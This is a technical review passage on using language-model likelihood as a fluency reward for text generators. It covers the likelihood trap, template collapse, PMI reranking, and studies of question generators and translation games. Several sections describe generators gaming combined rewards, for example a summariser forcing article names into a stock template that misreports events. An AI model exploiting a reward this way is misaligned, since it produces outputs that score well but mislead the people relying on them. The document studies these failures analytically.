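These examples come from the extreme end of the scale, where the text is obviously bad. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) studied the whole range in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. They asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations, each 30 tokens long, from a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to −58, a perplexity of about 7, and fell at higher values.

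One of Zhang and colleagues' prompts describes the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, winning the first four games of the season. A reasonable continuation about the team's players had a log-likelihood of −74 and a perplexity of about 12. A continuation that mostly repeated the prompt had a log-likelihood of −14 and a perplexity of about 1.6. Zhang and colleagues use the term "likelihood trap" for the range where human ratings of quality fall as likelihood rises.

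The location of the peak is uncertain. Each point on the curve averages only five texts, and raters agreed weakly even when they only had to choose the better of two continuations. Their agreement was 0.20 on a standard scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The range of likelihoods also depends on the prompt, so a cut-off at −58 removes almost none of the samples for some prompts and nearly half for others.

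Fewer than 0.5% of the model's own samples lay beyond the peak, where quality falls as likelihood rises. Someone who checked a fluency reward on ordinary samples would therefore see little of this decline and could reasonably conclude that likelihood tracks quality. Training on that reward then moves the generator towards the small region beyond the peak.

Even below the likelihood at which quality peaks, equally likely texts can differ in quality. Zhang and colleagues paired texts with the same total log-likelihood, one from plain random sampling and the other from sampling that favours probable tokens at each step. Raters clearly preferred the texts from the second method at one common setting.

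In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) found a similar peak with a smaller GPT-2 model. They asked 43 people to rate 300-token continuations of one passage, generated at four levels of cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Ratings for fluency, coherence and overall quality were highest at 3 bits per token, a perplexity of 8. The human-written continuation of a similar passage had a perplexity of about 39 under the same model. The best-rated machine text was much more predictable than the human text, probably because a surprising word from a small model is often a mistake.

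Their main finding concerns repetition. The share of repeated tokens in a text falls almost linearly as its cross-entropy rises. The relationship was nearly the same for every sampling method they tried, so the choice of method mattered mainly through the cross-entropy it produced. Repeats of longer sequences almost disappeared above about 3 bits. Larger versions of GPT-2 repeated themselves slightly less at the same cross-entropy. Basu and colleagues varied how they sampled from a fixed model and did not train anything, but their results suggest what a generator will write if a reward pushes its perplexity low enough. (They used the relationship to design a sampling method that holds perplexity at a chosen level, which a later section covers.)

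### Perplexity as a measure of quality

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2, which is small and old. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* covers more recent open models, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, with up to 14 billion parameters. It compares 48 combinations of a model and a method for making it write about a given subject. It measures perplexity with OLMo2-13B and fluency with a larger OLMo2 model, whose ratings agreed reasonably well with those of human raters. The rank correlation between average perplexity and average fluency was zero.

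Perplexity had zero correlation with fluency because, as in the carrot example described earlier, clear, plain text and loops both had low perplexity, while errors and inventive writing both had high perplexity. The share of distinct words in a text predicted fluency far better, with a correlation of 0.81. Some of the methods in the comparison make models repeat the target word, which favours a measure of word variety. Perplexity might do better on outputs with fewer loops, but a reward has to handle loops because training can produce them.

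Length distorts the mean score even when the writing stays the same, because early tokens are hard to predict when the model has little context. When Wang and colleagues split a two-sentence passage about the emperor Nero, the sentences had perplexities of 77 and 188 on their own, but 61 together. Removing the final punctuation mark from each passage in their collection, a change most readers would hardly notice, raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280.

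The score also depends on which model computes it. He, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles and scored their outputs with the original models. Under each original model, the fine-tuned version of the same size scored best. Under OPT-2.7b, a model from another family, the larger versions scored better. A fluency reward may therefore partly measure how closely the generator resembles the scoring model.

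### Whether the fault lies in training or in the mode

In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argue that training a model to maximise the likelihood of human text leaves it with too much probability on repeats and frequent words. In one of their comparisons, the model's top choice for the next token had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the words that people actually wrote.

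That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model's top choice is itself a mode and overuses common outcomes even when every probability is correct. The coin lands heads on only 60% of flips, but heads is the best guess for each flip, so a perfect model's top choice is heads 100% of the time.

Retraining experiments support their view more strongly. Welleck and colleagues added a term to the training objective that lowers the probability of unwanted repeats. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences and penalized it for predicting the next repeat. Both groups reduced repetition without making the models worse at predicting human text. A model can therefore predict well without giving loops as much probability as the original models did.

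Label smoothing, which is used to train many translation models, also makes empty translations more likely. It takes a little probability from the correct token and divides it evenly among all the others. With 10% divided among 32,000 tokens, the end marker gets about 3 in a million even at the first step, which gives the empty translation a log-likelihood of about −12.7. A good 30-token translation that averages −0.5 nats per token scores lower, at −15. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) reports that empty translations became much rarer without label smoothing, and almost vanished in a model that also learned from machine-made translation pairs.

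Yoshida and colleagues argue that a perfectly trained model can have a terrible mode as well. Suppose an input has n good outputs, all equally likely, and that a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. A perfect model gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/n and each bad one ε/10. The bad ones are more probable whenever

ε > 10/(n + 10)

The more good ways there are to write a text, the less noise it takes to make a bad text the most probable output. For a short sentence with 20 good translations, up to a third of the examples can be bad before this happens. A scientific paper might have 2^100 good abstracts, which lowers the limit to about 8 × 10^−30. If one example in a trillion is bad, each bad abstract is about 10^17 times as probable as any single good one, even though only one in a trillion samples from the model will be bad.

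Yoshida and colleagues tested this by searching several models exactly for the mode, the most likely output for a given input. The mode was empty for 57.7% of inputs to the translation model and 28.7% of inputs to a story-writing version of GPT-2. For LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model from 2023, it was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. For two versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was empty for 16% and 7.7%. The first version's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for another 46 instructions.

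The pattern across inputs fits this account. LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly answers to factual questions with one right answer. In translation, longer source texts had empty modes more often, even though the model assigned the empty output a lower probability for those texts. The number of good translations grows with length much faster than the probability of the empty output falls.

Searches for the most probable translation or story of a fixed length nearly always found fluent text, provided the length was enough for a full sentence. These searches covered outputs of at most 12 tokens. For LLaMA-7B, human raters preferred the outputs of beam search guided by a classifier that predicts output quality 55% of the time, and those of ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time. Highly likely text can therefore be good, as long as something other than likelihood excludes the bad texts.

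Both explanations can be true. Training can give loops more probability than the data justify, and a trace of bad data can give a bad text the highest score even when training is perfect. The evidence that models can stop looping without getting worse at prediction is good reason to attribute much of the looping to training. Yoshida and colleagues better explain the empty outputs from LLaMA, because those depend so strongly on how open-ended the prompt is.

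Fixing both problems would not remove the difficulty in the coin example. Yoshida and colleagues assume in their calculation that all good texts are equally probable, so without the noise, any of them could be the mode. Real texts differ in probability, and the most probable fluent one is likely to use common words and contain few specific details.

*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) applies greedy decoding to GPT-2 before and after the retraining that Welleck and colleagues proposed. The share of repeated four-token sequences within each text fell from 58% to 0.4%, but the similarity score between texts rose from 0.65 to 0.78.

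## How a reward that ignores the input produces one template for all inputs

Most fluency rewards depend only on the generated text. The scoring model computes p(y), the probability of the text y, without using the article, question or image x that y should address. *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen, 2023), a survey of chatbot failures, defines fluency as a property that one can estimate from a reply without the rest of the conversation.

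If q(x) is how often each input occurs, training on the fluency reward alone maximises

Σ q(x) Σ π(y|x) log p(y)

The reward log p(y), the language model's log-likelihood of the text y, does not depend on the input x, so the same text earns the highest reward for every input. A generator that maximises its average reward therefore writes that text every time. An entropy bonus spreads the output over several texts, but with the same probabilities for every input.

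A KL penalty towards a reference model that uses the input keeps the output partly dependent on that input. But as in the earlier example, a template that p favours overtakes a specific text once the penalty is weak enough. This can happen on every article, because p gives the template the same high score each time.

### Repetition within a text and sameness across texts

A summariser that writes the same sentence for every article may never repeat a word within it. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* measures repetition within a text as the share of its n-grams (sequences of n tokens) that are duplicates:

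seq-rep-n = 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

"X talks with Y about the Z" scores zero, the best possible value, however many summaries use it.

Measuring sameness requires comparing texts written for different inputs. In *Self-Repetition in Abstractive Neural Summarizers*, Salkar, Trikalinos and colleagues (2022) count the summaries that share a sequence of at least four words with another summary. In the CNN/DailyMail news collection, 69% of human-written summaries do, compared with 96% of those from BART, a widely used summarisation model. The human figure is a necessary baseline because some genres are formulaic even when people write them. For scientific papers, the human figure is 99%.

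*Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* defines Self-BLEU as the average BLEU score of each text against all the others. A compression ratio is the size of a collection divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip, and a higher ratio means more repeated strings. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends reporting Self-BLEU, compression ratios and shared long n-grams together because they correlate only weakly with one another.

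Word-for-word measures can miss a template with slots. "X talks with Y about the Z" doesn't have four fixed words in a row, so two summaries that use it with different names need not share any four-word sequence. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, replace each word with a part-of-speech tag and look for tag sequences that recur across a collection. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same tag sequence. When OLMo-7B, an open instruction-tuned model, summarised film reviews, about 97% of its summaries contained at least one common six-tag sequence. Changing the sampling settings changed that figure by only about a percentage point.

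One can also ask how much an output reveals about its input. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, start from an identity in information theory:

H(Y) = I(X;Y) + H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the total variety of the outputs, and H(Y|X) is the variety among outputs for the same input. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how strongly the output depends on the input. If a model varies its wording each time but writes things that would suit any input, H(Y|X) is high and I(X;Y) is near zero. Wang, Gui and colleagues call this "template collapse" and found it in the written reasoning of models they trained on puzzles and other tasks.

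One test of whether outputs depend on their inputs computes the likelihood of each output under every input in a batch and checks whether the true input gives the highest value. With 64 inputs, outputs that don't depend on their input pass about once in 64 tries. Across training runs, the best estimate tested of this dependence had a correlation of 0.39 with task success, while measures of entropy had slightly negative correlations with it.

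| Measure | A different loop in each text | One sentence for every input | A template with names in its slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate n-grams within a text | High | Low | Low |
| Sequences of four or more words shared between texts | Low | High | Can be low |
| Recurring part-of-speech sequences | Can be high | High | High |
| Identifying the input from the output | Can succeed | Fails | Succeeds, because the names give it away |

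The experiments in *RAGEN-2* rewarded task success rather than fluency, but the paper's proposed explanation may also apply to fluency rewards. When all of a model's attempts at a prompt earn similar task rewards, those rewards contribute little to the update, and terms that treat every input alike dominate it. In these experiments, those terms were the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. A fluency reward also treats every input alike, so it should have the most influence where outputs earn similar content rewards.

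### Adding a reward for content

Designers add a content reward to make the output depend on the input. The generator then gets a fluency reward for common wording and a content reward for details from the input. A stock sentence with slots can score well on both, because its fixed words are probable in any summary and its slots can hold whatever details the content reward counts.

Laban and colleagues use an example article about Chile's president cancelling two international summits after weeks of protests. One of their finished models summarised it as "Pinera cancelled the APEC summit at Santiago." In the stock template, the same story might become "Pinera talks with Chileans about the summit". That version keeps several useful keywords and reads smoothly, but it omits the cancellation and reports a conversation that the article does not mention.

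The reward is 5 × coverage + fluency. Coverage is the score from the fill-in-the-blank test described earlier, minus the share of blanks that the second model can fill without a summary. Human-written headlines in the data average 0.144 for coverage and 0.479 for fluency, which gives a reward of 1.20.

The table compares that average with three invented outputs. The template's coverage (0.094) is what Laban and colleagues measured for the first ten words of an article, and its fluency (0.75) is that of the best-scoring headline among their four printed examples. The values for the fixed sentence and the keyword list are guesses.

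| Output | Coverage | Fluency | Total, coverage weight 1 | Weight 5 | Weight 7 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed sentence for every article | 0 | 0.90 | **0.90** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Template with slots | 0.094 | 0.75 | 0.84 | **1.22** | 1.41 | 1.69 |
| Average human headline | 0.144 | 0.479 | 0.62 | 1.20 | **1.49** | 1.92 |
| List of keywords | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.40 | **2.00** |

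With these numbers, the headline scores highest only when the coverage weight is between about 5.4 and 8.6. Below that range the template scores highest, and at still lower weights the fixed sentence does. Above the range, the list of keywords scores highest. Other numbers would move these boundaries, but a designer who raises the coverage weight to eliminate templates risks getting lists of keywords instead.

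For many articles, some accurate, specific sentence would score higher than the template, but the generator has to find that sentence separately for each article. The template's fixed words earn reward on every article, so training reinforces them far more often than the wording of any single good summary.

### The Summary Loop

Laban and colleagues started their summariser from a small GPT-2 model and scored its fluency with another GPT-2, fine-tuned on news. The fluency model received only the summary. They report that once the summariser had settled on the pattern "X talks with Y about the Z", the keywords in its slots earned "a small but positive coverage". They also report that the sentences were often inaccurate because the model forced names from the article into the pattern.

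A rule called a guard rail discourages the template during training. The program keeps the last 100 summaries and counts the words at each position. A summary loses 2 points if any of its words appears at the same position in more than half of them. "Talks" in second place and "about" in fifth place both exceeded that threshold. The penalty is larger than the entire score of an average human headline, so the template is no longer worth using.

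Two other guard rails carry the same penalty, one for repeating a three-word sequence and the other for reaching the length limit without ending the summary. Of the final models' summaries, 2.5% still triggered the rule against templates, 2% the rule against repetition and 5% the rule against unfinished text.

The rule against templates works because it compares summaries with one another, which neither reward does. But it detects only words repeated in the same position. If half the summaries open with a surname and half with a full name, "talks" is the second word in one half and the third in the other, so it never passes 50% in either position. A generator that alternates evenly between three templates could also stay under the limit. The 2.5% figure may therefore understate how formulaic the final summaries were.

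Laban and colleagues do not isolate the fluency reward as the cause of the template. The coverage reward may have contributed, since it gives credit for names whether or not the statement about them is true. The arithmetic above shows that the combined reward can favour a template, which is weaker evidence than a training run without the fluency term would be. (Question generators rewarded for fluency have also settled on stock phrasings, as the next section describes.)

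The finished summariser with a 45-word target scored slightly higher than human-written summaries on both coverage (0.404 against 0.392) and fluency (0.627 against 0.612). In a manual check of 200 of its summaries, 24% contained inaccurate information and 18% contained ungrammatical sentences. Two earlier systems, trained on human summaries, had lower fluency scores (0.508 and 0.538) but fewer ungrammatical summaries (7% and 15%). A higher fluency score did not go with better grammar in these three systems, but three are too few to establish a trend. The system with the fewest errors also copied most of its text from the article in long stretches, which helps with grammar.

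### Generic text from models that use the input

Repeated templates remain a problem when a text is scored by p(y|x), its probability given the input. Standard summarisers, which are trained to predict human summaries from their sources, also overuse stock phrases. Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, found seven-word sequences that appeared in up to 70% of a system's summaries of medical evidence. Some sequences were up to 500 times as common as in the training summaries.

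Some of these phrases make factual claims. "There is insufficient evidence to support the use" states the result of a medical review, so a model that writes it by default may report the wrong conclusion. In one test by Salkar and colleagues, "however, there is insufficient evidence to" appeared in 1,086 of 6,440 summaries, including one about physics simulations. Repetition was worse when they used a summariser on a different kind of text from its training data, perhaps because it defaulted to familiar wording.

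Chatbots show the same tendency more plainly. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on film subtitles to reply to the previous line. Four replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its output, although only 0.45% of the training sentences contained "I don't know". When the input was "what is your name", the model gave "I don't know" a higher mean log-likelihood per token (−0.91) than "My name is Robert" (−1.55). Probability is divided among the possible names, as it was among the 990 specific texts in the earlier example, while "I don't know" can answer almost any question.

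Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, connect this to the number of acceptable replies. If a message has K equally good replies, none of them can have a probability above 1/K. They take K to be close to 1 in translation, but it is much larger in conversation. They also split the log-probability of a reply into two parts:

log p(y|x) = log p(S|x) + log p(y|S, x)

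S is the set of words in the reply, so the first part covers which words are chosen and the second covers their order. They argue that training on the first part favours frequent words, and that the second part largely reduces to p(y|S), a language-model probability that does not depend on the message. The derivation assumes that stock replies have nearly all the probability once the words are fixed. This is close to assuming the result, so the argument from the number of replies is more convincing.

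Jiang and de Rijke (2018), in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, review other explanations. One is that too little information about the message reaches the part of the network that writes the reply. They also suggest that the model becomes overconfident as it writes, so its early words increasingly determine the later ones. Their evidence for this is two plots of a model's replies to one message. These explanations and Wu, Jiang and colleagues' account could all be true of the same model.

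Human raters who read the conversation can also favour generic replies if they are asked only whether a reply makes sense. For *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues built a bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies sensible in context, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot. They judged 0% of the bot's replies specific to the conversation, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. A content reward based only on whether a reply makes sense in context would therefore score the bot above DialoGPT.

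### Subtracting the language-model score

Li and colleagues proposed choosing the reply that maximises

log p(y|x) − λ log p(y)

where x is the message, y is the reply and λ sets the penalty on replies that are probable regardless of the message. At λ = 1, the score measures how much more probable the message makes the reply, a quantity known as pointwise mutual information.

Suppose that after "what is your name", "I don't know" has a probability of 0.01 and "My name is Robert" has 0.002. Averaged across all messages, the probabilities are 0.005 for "I don't know" and 0.00002 for "My name is Robert". Ordinary likelihood favours "I don't know" by 5 to 1. But the question only doubles the probability of "I don't know", while it makes "My name is Robert" 100 times as likely. If the reward is the reply's log-probability given the message minus λ times its log-probability across all messages,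 "My name is Robert" scores higher for any λ above 0.29.

By Bayes' theorem, the same objective ranks replies in the same order as

(1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y)

The second term measures how well the reply predicts the message that prompted it. "I don't know" scores poorly because it could follow thousands of different messages.

Li and colleagues trained their models as usual and applied the objective only when choosing replies. Subtracting log p(y) raised BLEU on film dialogue from 1.28 to 1.74 and more than tripled the share of distinct words. On Twitter conversations, the version with log p(x|y) worked better, raising BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22 and the share of distinct word pairs from 0.107 to 0.270. Human judges also modestly preferred its replies to the baseline's, but they were told to favour specific replies, so their preference is better evidence of specificity than of overall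 quality.

A specific reply can still be poor. For the message "I'm losing my grip", the ordinary model wrote "I don't know what you are talking about", and the model with the subtracted term wrote "I'm the only one in the world."

Subtracting log p(y) also penalises good grammar, since grammatical text is more probable. In theory this should not matter when λ is below 1, because p(y|x) should penalise ungrammatical replies more than the subtraction rewards them. In practice, Li and colleagues found that p(y|x) did not always do so. They reduced the problem by subtracting the language-model score for only the first few words, which largely determine what a reply will say. Most of the grammatical errors came later.

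The version with log p(x|y) avoids most bad grammar by reranking a long list of replies that are already probable under the ordinary model. However, it needs a second model and can only choose from that list. On film dialogue, the lists were full of dull replies, and the gain was smaller.

### When to add likelihood and when to subtract it

A fluency reward adds log p(y), and the objective of Li and colleagues subtracts it. Bayes' theorem shows how both can be reasonable:

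log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x)

By Bayes' rule, log p(y|x) = log p(x|y) + log p(y) − log p(x). The last term is the same for every output y, so it does not affect the ranking. A score based on p(y|x) therefore already includes log p(y) with a weight of 1. Objectives are easier to compare when each is written as log p(x|y) + a log p(y), where a is the total weight on fluency.

| Score | Total weight on fluency, a |
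|---|---|
| log p(x\|y) | 0 |
| log p(y\|x) − λ log p(y) | 1 − λ |
| log p(y\|x), or log p(x\|y) + log p(y) | 1 |
| log p(y\|x) + w log p(y) | 1 + w |
| log p(y) | No limit, since the input does not count |

Adding log p(y) makes sense when the content score measures only how well the output identifies the input, because nothing else in the score would favour readable text. When the content score is p(y|x), adding log p(y) counts fluency twice and pushes the output towards generic text. Subtracting some of log p(y) makes sense if the most probable replies are too generic, as long as enough weight on fluency remains to keep the output grammatical.

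Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Pretraining the Noisy Channel Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, added log p(y) and still got less generic replies from systems that handle tasks such as booking trains and hotels. They scored replies with a weighted sum of log p(y|x), log p(x|y), log p(y) and a length bonus. The weights they chose for their three datasets correspond to *a* values of about 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, so they weighted fluency at least as heavily as ordinary likelihood does.

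On MultiWOZ, a collection of booking dialogues, this raised a combined score for task success and similarity to human replies from 96.1 to 100.1, with about the same number of parameters. In a test with larger models, removing log p(y) hurt performance more than removing any other term. The average reply grew from 12.9 to 17.3 words, close to the human average of 16.9. The length bonus explains much of that growth, since adding it alone to the ordinary model produced replies averaging 17.7 words.

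A high weight on fluency probably works in booking dialogues because the request and the database leave few correct replies, so the most probable reply is more likely to be useful. In open conversation, many good replies split the probability, so a lower weight is safer. These equations assume that the separately trained models are consistent with one another. They are only roughly consistent, so designers still have to tune the weights.

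By this reasoning, Laban and colleagues were right to add a fluency reward, because their coverage score does not reward grammar. The score resembles log p(x|y) in that it measures how much of the article a model can recover from the summary, but it checks only keywords. A sentence of the form "X talks with Y about the Z" can help a model recover the names in an article as well as a true sentence does. The generator can therefore use this template because it is fluent, and lose little or no coverage by misreporting what happened.

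## Experiments that rewarded generators for fluency

Four earlier studies, published between 2017 and 2020, compared the same generator with and without a fluency reward, which Laban and colleagues did not do. Three trained question generators, and the fourth trained a pair of translation models. All the generators were small recurrent networks that made many mistakes even before reinforcement learning, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

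### Fluent questions that miss the answer

Yuan and colleagues built a generator that reads a Wikipedia passage with one phrase marked as the answer, and writes a question that the phrase should answer. They first trained it to imitate the questions in SQuAD, which crowdworkers wrote about such passages. For the fluency reward, they trained a recurrent language model on more than 80,000 SQuAD questions and used its negative perplexity on each generated question. They also tried an answerability reward. A question-answering program read the passage and answered the generated question, and the reward measured how closely its answer matched the marked phrase, on a scale from 0 to 100.

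| Generator | Perplexity | Answerability | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 153.2 | 45.6 | 4.9 |
| Full generator, no reward | 175.7 | 65.3 | 10.2 |
| Full generator, fluency reward | 155.6 | 61.1 | 9.2 |
| Full generator, answerability reward | 300.9 | 74.2 | 10.5 |
| Full generator, both rewards | 183.1 | 70.2 | 9.2 |
| Human questions | 87.7 | 70.5 | – |

The fluency reward cut perplexity by 11%, which closed less than a quarter of the gap to human questions. The average output remained less probable than human writing and far from the extreme scores that repetitive loops can reach, but answerability and BLEU still fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that fluency and answerability compete because a question often needs rare keywords to point to the right answer, and these keywords raise perplexity.

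The simple baseline fits that explanation. It had a slightly lower perplexity than the fluency-rewarded generator, but its questions depended only weakly on the answer. For a passage about a court ruling that a Dublin college could require its teachers to speak Gaelic, the baseline generated "what did the court of justice not claim to do?" The fluency-rewarded generator produced "what language did the court of justice decide to speak?" This is good English, but the passage doesn't mention the court choosing a language to speak.

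Yuan and colleagues also printed questions that differently trained generators wrote for the same passages and answers:

| Fluency reward | Perplexity | Answerability | Answerability reward | Perplexity | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what was the name of the library that was listed on the grainger market? | 73 | 0 | the grainger market architecture was listed in 1954 by what? | 775 | 100 |
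| what are the main areas of southern california? | 114 | 0 | southern california is famous for what? | 269 | 17 |
| what was the goal of the imperial academy of medicine? | 44 | 19 | why were confucian scholars attracted to the medical profession? | 405 | 74 |
| what is an example of a theory that can be solved in theory? | 38 | 0 | in complexity theory, it is known as what? | 194 | 100 |

Three of the four fluency-rewarded questions are more predictable than the average human question. The most predictable is nonsense built on a stock opening, "what is an example of". The generator with both rewards began its question for that passage with the same nine words as this one. The question about Confucian scholars is grammatical but has a perplexity of 405. A language model trained on SQuAD questions measures how closely a sentence resembles a typical SQuAD question, and few of those ask about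 Confucian scholars or put "what" at the end.

Four examples are too few to show how often the generator used stock openings. Yuan and colleagues also published no human ratings, so their results do not show whether readers would have found the rewarded questions more fluent.

### A loop and lower human ratings

In *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, Hosking and Riedel (2019) rebuilt the generator of Yuan and colleagues, trained it on the same kinds of reward, and asked people to rate some of the results. They also tried a discriminator, a model that estimates whether a person or the generator wrote a question. The changes below are relative to the generator before reinforcement learning, which had a BLEU score of 13.5.

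| Reward | Change in perplexity | Change in answerability | Change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | −13.4 | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Answerability | +226 | +3.9 | −4.5 |
| Fluency and answerability | −16.3 | +2.0 | −2.6 |
| Fixed discriminator | −9.4 | −2.1 | −1.8 |

One passage traces Methodist beliefs to the writings of the church's founders, with John and Charles Wesley as the marked answer. The generator trained only on fluency kept repeating "according to the writings of the church 's founders" and never produced a question. Hosking and Riedel say it "has learned to repeat common phrase templates".

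Hosking and Riedel's example shows a phrase repeated within one text, not a template shared by many texts. Eight of the nine tokens in the phrase come from the passage, because this generator can copy words from its input, and only "according" is new. "According to" may well have been a stock opening in other outputs, but they printed only this one output from the fluency-only generator.

The generator probably did not loop in most of its outputs, because its BLEU score would then have fallen by far more than 1.9 points. Loops in just 8% of the outputs would account for the whole 13.4-point fall in perplexity, assuming that perplexity started near the 176 that Yuan and colleagues measured, that each loop had a perplexity of about 5, and that the other outputs did not change.

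In the human evaluation, three workers rated each of 300 questions from 1 to 5. The generator rewarded for both fluency and answerability scored 3.05 for fluency and 2.75 for relevance, compared with 3.34 and 3.12 for the generator trained without rewards. Human-written questions scored 4.67 for fluency and 4.72 for relevance. The rewarded generator's fluency rating fell even though it had the largest improvement in perplexity in the table.

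Hosking and Riedel did not have people rate the generator trained on fluency alone, so the answerability reward may have caused some or all of the decline. The generator trained only on that reward produced questions such as "who in anglicans ?", which does little more than indicate where the answer is.

Across all the rated questions, the correlation between the language-model score and human fluency ratings was 0.355, so the score accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ratings. The score identified the worst questions fairly well but was poor at separating mediocre ones from good ones. Using such a score as a reward can help a generator stop writing gibberish, but after that, further gains in the reward are weak evidence of better quality.

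### Small gains and a penalty for rare names

Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, had people rate a generator trained on fluency alone and found a much milder effect. They used HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining several facts. The reward was again negative perplexity, computed with BERT, a pretrained masked language model that they fine-tuned on the same collection.

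Xie and colleagues compared the fluency reward with an answerability reward and a relevance reward. The relevance reward came from a classifier that read both the document and the question. They trained the classifier to tell real questions from ones that belonged to another document or had the wrong names in them. Workers then rated questions about 200 documents.

| Reward | Human fluency rating (1–5) | Answerable (0–1) | Unreadable | Length relative to human questions | Gain in fluency reward |
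|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 0.67 | 11.8% | 1.44 | – |
| Fluency | 4.07 | 0.61 | 10.7% | 1.14 | 1.48 |
| Relevance | 4.24 | 0.70 | 4.4% | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| Answerability | 3.82 | 0.46 | 11.0% | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| All three | 4.10 | 0.53 | 10.0% | 1.13 | 1.57 |

The fluency reward raised the fluency rating by only 0.09, and Xie and colleagues describe the result as similar to the baseline. Part of this gain may be due to length, because the rating for a readable question depended on its number of grammatical errors, and the fluency-rewarded questions were about a fifth shorter, with less room for errors.

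The relevance reward improved fluency nearly three times as much. Its classifier learned to reject questions with misplaced names, and such questions often make no sense in any context. The answerability reward raised the average fluency reward by 1.30, though not significantly, while the human fluency rating fell.

Xie and colleagues looked at individual questions to see why the fluency reward had so little effect. The question "Dan Smith was born in what year? Dan Smith" got a high reward, while the same question about the film director Kenji Mizoguchi got a low one. Both questions wrongly repeat the name at the end, but the language model assigns a much lower probability to "Kenji Mizoguchi" than to "Dan Smith".

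The penalty for a rare name can be larger than anything the generator gains by writing better. For example, suppose a ten-token question has a perplexity of 8.85, the average for human questions under this scoring model. If a rarer name adds 5 nats in total, the perplexity rises to 14.6 and the reward falls by 5.7, almost four times the average improvement from training on the reward. The effect is strongest in short texts because the penalty is averaged over fewer tokens.

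Another question with a high reward was "Eleven: A Music Company was born in what year?" It has the same wording as the one about Dan Smith, with a company in place of a person. The generator that produced these examples was trained on all three rewards, and the answerability reward is at least as likely as the fluency reward to have caused the repeated template. With the answerability reward alone, 45% of the questions contained "what year", compared with 11% before training, probably because many HotpotQA questions are about dates and the question-answering model had learned this pattern.

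### Keeping a translation game in English

A fluency reward is more useful when another reward degrades the language. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) sets up a game between two translation models. The first translates a French image caption into English, and the second translates that English into German. The first model's reward is the log-probability that the second assigns to the correct German caption. This reward does not require the intermediate text to remain English.

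Without a further constraint, it did not. German translations improved while the English got much worse. Lee and colleagues then added the log-likelihood of the English message under a recurrent language model. They also tried a grounding reward from a model that matches captions to pictures, which was higher when the English message identified the right image. The main results are averages over three runs:

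| Rewards for the first translator | BLEU of the English message | BLEU of the final German |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the game) | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German translation only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| German and grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| German and fluency, scoring model trained on Wikipedia | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| German and fluency, scoring model trained on MS COCO image captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| German, fluency (Wikipedia) and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
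| German, fluency (MS COCO) and grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |

The fluency reward recovered 62% of the lost English BLEU when the scoring model was trained on Wikipedia, and 86% when it was trained on image captions, which resemble the text in the game. The German also improved. This is the clearest success for a fluency reward in the four studies.

With the fluency reward added, the translator produced plainer English than the original. It overused frequent tokens, and its vocabulary on the caption data shrank from 2,867 distinct tokens before the game to 2,438. With the German reward alone, the vocabulary had grown to 3,197. But the fluency reward also made individual sentences less repetitive. The share of tokens in a sentence that were distinct was 0.78 with both rewards, compared with 0.65 with the German reward alone.

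The fluency reward harmed the translation of adjectives most. The translator trained on German alone reproduced 32% of the adjectives in the human translations, and adding the reward cut this to 21%. For determiners, such as "the" and "a", the figure rose from 57% to 72%. In one example, a man in a black jacket became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", followed by a full stop and stray quotation marks.

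The translator's reward was a summed log-likelihood, so each extra token could only lower it. Quotation marks are common in the text that people use to train language models and rare in image captions. That explains why adding them lowered the reward only slightly, but not why the translator added anything after the full stop. Lee and colleagues note that the translator had no explicit incentive to end its message. If it failed to stop, quotation marks may have been the filler that lowered the reward least.

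The grounding reward restored some of the lost detail. It raised the adjective figure to 33%, and the output again described the man's jacket as black. It also prevented a kind of error that a language model cannot detect. In one run without grounding, the translators came to use "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human translation had "child". "A punk sitting" is ordinary English, so its likelihood barely reflects the change in meaning.

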